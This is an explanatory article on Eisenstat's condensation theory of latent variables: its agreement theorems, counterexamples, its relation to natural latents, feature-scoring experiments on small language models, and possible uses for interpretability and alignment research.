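- The latents form a Bayesian network in which the parents of each latent are the latents with strictly larger contribution sets. Once one knows its parents, a latent gives no further information about any latent that isn't below it.

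Theorem 5.15 shows how any two perfect condensations of the same given variables agree. For any set S, consider the collection in each condensation of all latents whose contribution sets contain S, including the latent for S itself. Each of these two collections determines the other.

The case of S = {1, 2}, with agents Alice and Bob, shows why. By the first condition, Alice's collection for {1, 2} is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob's latents that contribute to X₁ determine X₁, so they determine Alice's collection. His latents that contribute to X₂ determine it for the same reason. Because these two groups of latents are independent given the latents they share, the shared latents must determine Alice's collection by themselves. The shared latents are Bob's collection for {1, 2}, so his collection determines Alice's. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that Alice's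 collection determines Bob's, and repeating the argument extends the result to larger sets.

The agreement is between collections of latents, so individual latents may differ. In the three-word example, Alice might store only which of the two words came up, while Bob stores the whole word beneath the topic. Bob's simple score for one word is 3 bits because he stores the topic twice, but his conditioned score is still 2. Their latents for word 1 don't determine each other alone, but they do when each is combined with the topic.

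### Data with no perfect condensation

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these bits are independent and together determine the third. A latent that contributed to two of them would have to be a function of each one separately, and since the two bits are independent, it would have to be constant. That leaves three separate latents, which the Bayesian network requires to be independent. The three bits would then be independent too, which is impossible because any two determine the third.

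Demski traces such failures to the fact that interaction information can be negative. For three variables, this quantity is

$$I(X_1;X_2) - I(X_1;X_2 \mid X_3),$$

where I(U; V) is the number of bits of information that U and V give about each other. In a perfect condensation it equals the entropy of the latent that contributes to all three variables, which can't be negative. Here it is 0 − 1, or −1 bit. A near-perfect condensation isn't possible either, because the excess costs for the three single questions and the question about all three bits must add up to at least 1 bit. Storing each bit separately puts this whole excess on the question about all three. Storing X₁ and X₂ together in a latent that contributes to everything makes that question cost the minimum, but then every single question costs 2 bits instead of 1.

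A coin of unknown bias also has no perfect condensation. Suppose the coin is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of heads. The bias is the natural latent to posit, but one flip doesn't reveal it. Any pair of results is possible for two flips, so only a constant latent could be a function of each flip separately, and a constant can't account for the dependence between the flips.

The bias is still worth positing. Recording 100 flips separately takes 100 bits, while recording the bias and then the flips takes 1 + 100 × 0.47, or about 48 bits, which is almost exactly the joint entropy. But answering a question about a single flip now takes 1.47 bits instead of 1. As Gillen and Chiang point out, the excess is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after one sees the answers.

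Their example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on some questions but very badly on most. A model that generates all the points from a single vector, as many neural networks do, scores well only on the question about all 36. A model with separate latents for the group centres, the cluster centres and the clusters' common shape comes much closer to a perfect score on most questions, because one point gives a fair idea of where its cluster is.

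### Agreement when the scores are imperfect

Theorem 6.8 extends the agreement result to cases like these. It applies when several groups of given variables each nearly determine the same one of Alice's latents. It bounds how much uncertainty about that latent can remain after one learns all of Bob's latents that contribute to at least one variable in every group. The bound adds up how far each group falls short of determining Alice's latent and how far Bob's latents depart from the independence that a Bayesian network requires.

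Each step of the argument can use an inequality that replaces the exact reasoning about Alice and Bob:

$$H(W \mid C) \le H(W \mid U) + H(W \mid V) + I(U;V \mid C).$$

Here W is Alice's latent, U and V are two collections of Bob's latents, and C is what the two collections have in common.

Suppose Alice and Bob both model 2,000 flips of the coin, and Alice includes its bias as a latent. The first thousand flips nearly determine the bias, and so do the second thousand. If Bob's latents are close to satisfying the independence condition, the ones that contribute to both halves must therefore nearly determine the bias too. These might include a latent that contributes only to flips 1,000 and 1,001. It can be excluded by requiring latents to contribute also to a third group, all the other flips, which nearly determines the bias as well. Each added group narrows the set of Bob's latents but adds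 to the error.

So the theorem always gives a bound, but the bound may be too loose to be interesting. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a set of conditions that make it tight, which he calls almost perfect condensation:

- Size: there are not too many latents.
- Reconstruction: any set of observations that includes more than some threshold number of the variables in a latent's contribution set nearly determines the latent.
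- Markov: take two collections of latents, each of which includes everything above any of its members. The two must be nearly independent, given the latents they have in common.

The coin passes the reconstruction test if the threshold is high enough. A further condition, being well-separated, requires any two contribution sets to differ by enough variables, with an exception for latents that contribute to only one variable.

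According to Eisenstat, if two almost perfect condensations are both well-separated, their latents correspond one to one. If only one is well-separated, each of its latents corresponds to a group of latents in the other. If neither is, each latent in one is still approximately determined by a small set of latents in the other. He says he can prove theorems like these, but he introduced the definition without formally stating or proving them, and he considers several of its details somewhat arbitrary.

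His worked example uses biased dice drawn at random from a bag. Each observation is the sum of a few rolls, such as one roll from each of two dice, and each die contributes to many observations. With 10 dice and 1,000 observations, each die would contribute to about 200. A single sum reveals little about either die's bias, but many sums together reveal both. The latents are the bias of each die and, for each observation, a variable representing the randomness of its rolls. The example requires the dice to be spread evenly across the observations, so that no two contribute to nearly the same ones. Eisenstat would like less artificial examples.

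There is also an exact link between these conditions and the conditioned score. Write Y^A for all the latents fetched for a question A. The excess cost of the question is

$$\chi(A) - H(X_A) = D_A + H(Y^A \mid X_A),$$

where D_A measures how far the fetched latents depart from the Bayesian network, and the other term is the uncertainty about them that the answers leave. Neither term can be negative. If the excess is small for every question, both the reconstruction and Markov conditions therefore hold approximately, although the size condition doesn't follow.

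The converse needs a stronger reconstruction condition, as the coin example shows. The coin's latents satisfy the network exactly, so D_A is zero, but a question about one flip still has an excess of 0.47 bits because one flip gives too little information about the bias. Almost perfect condensation allows this excess, since one flip is below the threshold. Another option is to keep the reconstruction condition and change the score so that it doesn't count uncertainty about latents that are only weakly related to the question.

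### Trees, random walks and magnets

Counting observations is a crude way to measure what they reveal. If a latent describes the shape of a region in an image, fifty clustered points reveal less about the shape than fifty scattered ones. Eisenstat's more general definition replaces the count with a relation that one can choose to suit the data. For instance, the relation might require every point in the region to lie near some observed point.

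This still leaves a problem with features of intermediate size. Suppose one latent gives the rough shape of a tree and another gives the details of a branch. To show that another agent's concept of the tree doesn't depend on the details of the branch, one could try to recover the tree's shape from points that avoid the branch. This works for a twig but not for a large branch, because the remaining points don't determine the tree's rough shape.

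A random walk has the same difficulty in a simpler form. At each moment the walker takes one step up or down, and the given variables are its positions over time. One can pick a moment near the middle as a cut point, make the walker's position there a latent, and then cut each half in the same way until no moments are left. The Markov condition holds exactly wherever one cuts. But two agents who choose different cut points get different latents, which don't match one to one. Still, a few latents from one agent usually give a fairly good idea of any latent from the other. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best anyone can do.

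He asks the same about the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large domains that contain smaller islands, with similar shapes at every scale. Physicists describe such systems with coarse-grained variables that average over blocks, and there is more than one scheme for choosing them. Eisenstat asks what the agreement theorem implies about how two of these schemes relate, which is still an open question.

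### Strings instead of random variables

Entropy requires a probability distribution, but an agent often has just one body of data. The algorithmic version of condensation, also called Kolmogorov condensation, replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a string. The given variables become particular strings, such as the actual answers at the information desk, and the latents become the text of the notebooks.

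Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simple form of condensation. A top program has access to a list of strings and must print all the observations. The score for a subset of the observations is the total length of what is left after deleting as many strings as possible while the program still prints that subset correctly. For a picture of two red squares on a black background, the list would ideally contain strings for the general idea of a red square, for each particular square and for the background. Printing one red pixel then requires the top program, the general string and one square's string, which is a lot for one pixel. The same three pieces are enough to print the whole square, so the square's score is close to ideal.

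A string can't be shorter than one bit, which is a problem when each observation carries less than one bit of information. Take 1,000 random bits of which about 70% are ones. Their entropy is about 0.88 bits each, so a good compressor needs roughly 880 bits. If every observation has its own string, the strings take up at least 1,000 bits, and knowing the 70% figure doesn't reduce that total. The model will either leave out the 70% figure or combine observations into shared strings, in which case answering a question about one bit requires reading a string that encodes many.

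Demski's *Condensation & Relevance* (2026) suggests letting symbols count as different numbers of bits. A symbol with probability p would count as log₂(1/p) bits. If sun, cloud and rain were equally likely, each day's weather could then have its own symbol of about 1.58 bits. Demski wasn't sure how best to work this out in full. Gillen attributes a similar, possibly unfinished idea to Eisenstat, in which the top string specifies a probability distribution over the other strings and each of them counts as a number of bits that depends on its probability. In the example above, a one would then count as about 0.51 bits and a zero as about 1.74, for an average of 0.88. Gillen finds this cleaner in theory but harder to use on examples, and most useful concepts take up more than one bit anyway.

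## Condensation compared with natural latents, and its use for alignment

To monitor what an AI is thinking, or to give it a goal in human terms, people need its concepts to correspond to their own. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning to hurt anyone has to find the part that represents harm, which may not exist. Two models can make the same predictions about everything observable and still have completely different internal variables.

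In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) think that concepts mostly converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before hearing it. Neural networks also seem to contain much structure that people can interpret. Wentworth and Lorell still want a guarantee that concepts will converge, and so does Eisenstat. In *Research directions in condensation*, he explains that to be useful, his theory needs conditions loose enough for interesting data to meet them, but strict enough that any two models meeting them have nearly the same latents.

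### Natural latents

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be parts of the world that two agents both predict. A latent variable Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of each other, given Λ.
- Redundancy: any single part determines Λ.

Both conditions have approximate versions that allow an error of up to ε bits. Approximate redundancy means that H(Λ | Xᵢ) is at most ε for every part Xᵢ. Approximate mediation means that the parts still share at most ε bits of information once Λ is known.

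The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Measuring one small chunk gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and anyone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about a distant chunk by measuring the first.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, but not necessarily redundancy. The inequality behind Eisenstat's agreement theorem also works here:

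$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda_B).$$

All three terms on the right are small, so Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. Informally, both parts carry the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent has to account for everything the parts share.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which face came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the first. The theorem therefore implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that face. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority face exactly.

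Natural latents are also the only latents with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whatever he chooses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The guarantee is useful only if a natural latent exists, and often none does. The bias of a die is a poor natural latent over single rolls, for the same reason that a coin of unknown bias has no perfect condensation. Wentworth and Lorell address this by grouping the rolls into large batches.

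### From one theory to the other

Wentworth's theory has one latent over a whole set of variables, while a condensation has many, each with its own contribution set. In March 2026 Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang worked out how to convert one into the other.

For any subset of the given variables in a perfect condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two variables in the subset together satisfy mediation, because every other latent contributes to at most one. They also satisfy a weaker form of redundancy, in which they can be recovered from the subset even if any one variable is left out, because each of these latents also contributes to another variable, which determines it. Gillen and Chiang call this collection of latents a weak natural latent. If every conditioned score is within ε bits of the joint entropy, both conditions hold to within ε bits.

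A small change to the three-word example shows why the latent may be only a weak one. If another coin flip decides whether words 1 and 2 are both in English or both in French, while word 3 is always in English, then the gathered latents for all three words are the topic and the language. Any two words reveal both, but word 3 alone reveals only the topic.

No ordinary natural latent exists over these three words. Such a latent would have to be a function of both word 1 and word 3, so it could contain only the topic, but words 1 and 2 are still dependent given the topic because they share a language. The data do have a perfect condensation, with the topic assigned to all three words and the language to the first two.

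Gillen and Chiang also show that a subset yields an ordinary natural latent when nearly all the information its members share is in latents that contribute to every one of them. Words 1 and 2 alone meet this condition, because each reveals both the topic and the language.

Going the other way is simpler. Given a natural latent Λ with error ε, let Λ contribute to everything, store each Xᵢ under its own tag, and leave all the other latents empty. The conditioned score for a question A is then

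$$\chi(A) = H(\Lambda) + \sum_{i \in A} H(X_i \mid \Lambda) \le H(\Lambda) + H(X_A \mid \Lambda) + \varepsilon = H(X_A) + H(\Lambda \mid X_A) + \varepsilon \le H(X_A) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first ε comes from mediation and the second from redundancy, so the condensation has twice the error of the natural latent.

This makes agreement between natural latents a special case of agreement between condensations. If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent over the same variables, the construction turns these into two perfect condensations. By Eisenstat's theorem, the latents that contribute to all the variables in one condensation determine those in the other. Each condensation has only one such latent, the natural latent, so the two natural latents determine each other.

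### Is there a correct set of concepts?

The two theories come from different philosophical positions. According to Demski in *Condensation*, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests that there is one universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat would rather explain what agents have in common without assuming this. Demski adds that condensation's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to relabelling. Eisenstat calls Theorem 6.8 the "objectivity theorem".

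The gap is also narrower from Wentworth's side, because his and Lorell's guarantee holds only between agents who make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, divided up in the same way. Gillen and Chiang say that "inter-subjective" would be more precise than "objective" for condensation's concepts, because those concepts depend on the agents having similar observations. The same could be said of natural latents. Eisenstat's view fits best with his random-walk example, where two agents' latents correspond only loosely.

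### Scoring the features of language models

Eisenstat's paper defines what makes a condensation good but gives no method for finding one. In April 2026, Jan Kirchner tried computing the score for concepts extracted from small language models.

Kirchner started by training a tiny four-layer model on the three-word topic data. A weighted sum of the model's internal activations recovered the topic perfectly, but it didn't show which words the topic contributes to. One way to decide is to delete the topic from the activations and see which predictions get worse. Only the predictions of words 2 and 3 do, because the model predicts word 1 before it receives any input that could reveal the topic. This method therefore produces the misfiled version of the example, with its higher scores. Kirchner instead assigned each feature to the words it was correlated with, which gave the correct filing.

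For the larger experiments he took 50,000 windows of text, ran each through a model and recorded the activations at the last token, a token being a word or piece of a word. He then extracted features in three ways:

- A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in the activations, only a few of which are active on any one input.
- Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most.
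- Random projections are meaningless directions, included as a control.

He turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable with a threshold, found the token positions it was correlated with, and kept the most informative features. He also stored every token whole under its own tag, so that the latents always determined the text. He then measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing only the whole tokens.

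The first test used artificial data with a known answer. Each sequence had eight tokens and seven hidden yes-or-no properties: one shared by all eight tokens, one by each half and one by each adjacent pair. Each property was present 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true properties. It scored best when the threshold made each feature active 15% of the time, although the procedure had not been given that figure. The other two methods scored much lower.

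The ranking was the same on the first eight words of texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Sparse autoencoders came first, then principal components, then random projections, both in a small model and in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The gaps were smaller than on the artificial data. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it was informative about nearly all eight words. The top principal component mostly indicated whether the last word was a function word.

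Principal components clearly outperformed the autoencoder's features on a task where GPT-2 small reads five random words, then the first one again, and should predict the second. The shared concept is the identity of the repeated word, which is one of 50 and so carries about 5.6 bits. Each autoencoder feature picked out a single word, such as "gym" or "pen". Four such features together carry less than 0.6 bits, because 92% of the time none is active. Each principal component was active for about 20% of the words, so four of them can carry up to 2.9 bits. The principal components' lead shrank when Kirchner cut the list from 50 words to eight.

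This result is also some evidence that the test isn't circular. The autoencoder did worse here even though its features were no less correlated with the text, so the score doesn't seem to simply favour the method that finds the most correlated features. That was a concern because Kirchner assigned features to positions by correlation, and the score rewards features that are informative about several positions. The score seems instead to measure how well the form of the features matches the form of the shared concept.

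No method saved more than about 0.1 bits on random 12-token windows of web text, on sentences made by filling the slots of a template independently, or on two-digit addition, which GPT-2 can't do. Kirchner used token positions as the given variables, and the third token of one random window has no particular relation to the third token of another, so the web result doesn't mean that ordinary text has no shared concepts.

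These are early results from a procedure with about a dozen arbitrary choices. The ranking of the methods stayed the same under the variations Kirchner tried, but he cautions against relying on the exact number of bits. More importantly, he didn't test the agreement theorem. He suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether the ones that score well find the same concepts for the same positions, but nobody seems to have published that test.

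Some evidence about the first half of it is discouraging. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. When the autoencoders extracted about 131,000 features from one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Other researchers have found that the choice of architecture can make features more consistent.

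The 30% figure doesn't contradict Eisenstat's theorem. The theorem applies to latents that condense the data well, and Paulo and Belrose didn't measure how well theirs did. It also concerns collections of latents, so two autoencoders could split a variable differently among their latents and still agree when those latents are taken together. A test that matched features one at a time would probably miss that agreement.

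### What condensation could do for alignment

In *Condensation*, Demski suggests two ways to use the idea. Researchers could treat a network's activations as the given variables and condense them into more interpretable features, or design new kinds of models whose structure resembles a condensation. A commenter also proposed organizing an AI system's external memory as a condensation. Many such systems already store documents with tags or summaries, and a condensed memory might make it easier to see why the system retrieved what it did.

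Kirchner's results suggest a more modest use, which is to compare methods of extracting features. Sparse autoencoders often split one variable into many features, as with the 50 words. Those features all contribute to the same positions, so a method that merges them should score better. Someone could test this prediction in larger models.

Demski expanded on the link with interpretability in his 2026 post on relevance. Condensation rewards organizing information so that each piece is easy to find in one place. For example, a reader can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, and can usually tell what a paper is about from its title and abstract. Recognizing the subject of a photograph, by contrast, takes the whole image, and neural networks often spread a piece of information across a whole vector in much the same way.

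A commenter on the review asked why the theory should give hope, given that different AIs might organize information differently, proving anything useful about them might be too hard for people, and an AI forced to be interpretable might not be competitive. Demski replied that the theory proves different minds will organize information alike under some conditions and provides a framework for proving more. On competitiveness, he said that interpretability in condensation comes from a kind of usefulness, so there is "at least some hope". The commenter remained pessimistic about mathematical theories for alignment, partly because questionable assumptions make it easy to misread what the theorems cover.

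Demski uses "useful" to mean easy to retrieve, but a real AI also has limited computation. Computational limits also matter for translation between agents. A large number determines its prime factors, so the entropy of the factors given the number is zero, yet finding them may be infeasible. Similarly, an AI's latents could determine a human concept without anyone being able to work out that concept from them. Natural latents have the same limitation, and Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

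Searching for a good condensation also takes a lot of computation. Eight tokens have 255 possible contribution sets, and 50 tokens have about a quadrillion. Kirchner wondered whether grammar could reduce the number, for instance by allowing only sets that form a phrase or clause. This would also replace token positions with units that mean something in ordinary text.

Demski's complaint that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial applies less to the commenter's memory systems, where software could fetch every document with a matching tag, than to neural networks, which don't obviously retrieve information by tag. A reader of a later sketch of the algorithmic version saw a closer resemblance to parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components and estimates which matter for each input. The match is imperfect because retraining a component can change which observations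 it affects, while condensation seems to keep that set fixed.

Choosing the given variables may be the hardest problem in using condensation for alignment. The theorems apply only if a human and an AI share these variables. Demski notes that the two need only agree that the variables exist, for instance as the readings of certain instruments, not on everything about them. Eisenstat also allows latents to contain information that the given variables lack, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of old ones. But the agreement theorems are informative only about latents that the given variables nearly determine. If an AI forms a concept that the shared variables do not nearly determine, the theory does not guarantee that people will have a matching one.

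Few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole area has one to ten full-time researchers, and lists Eisenstat alongside Wentworth and Lorell.
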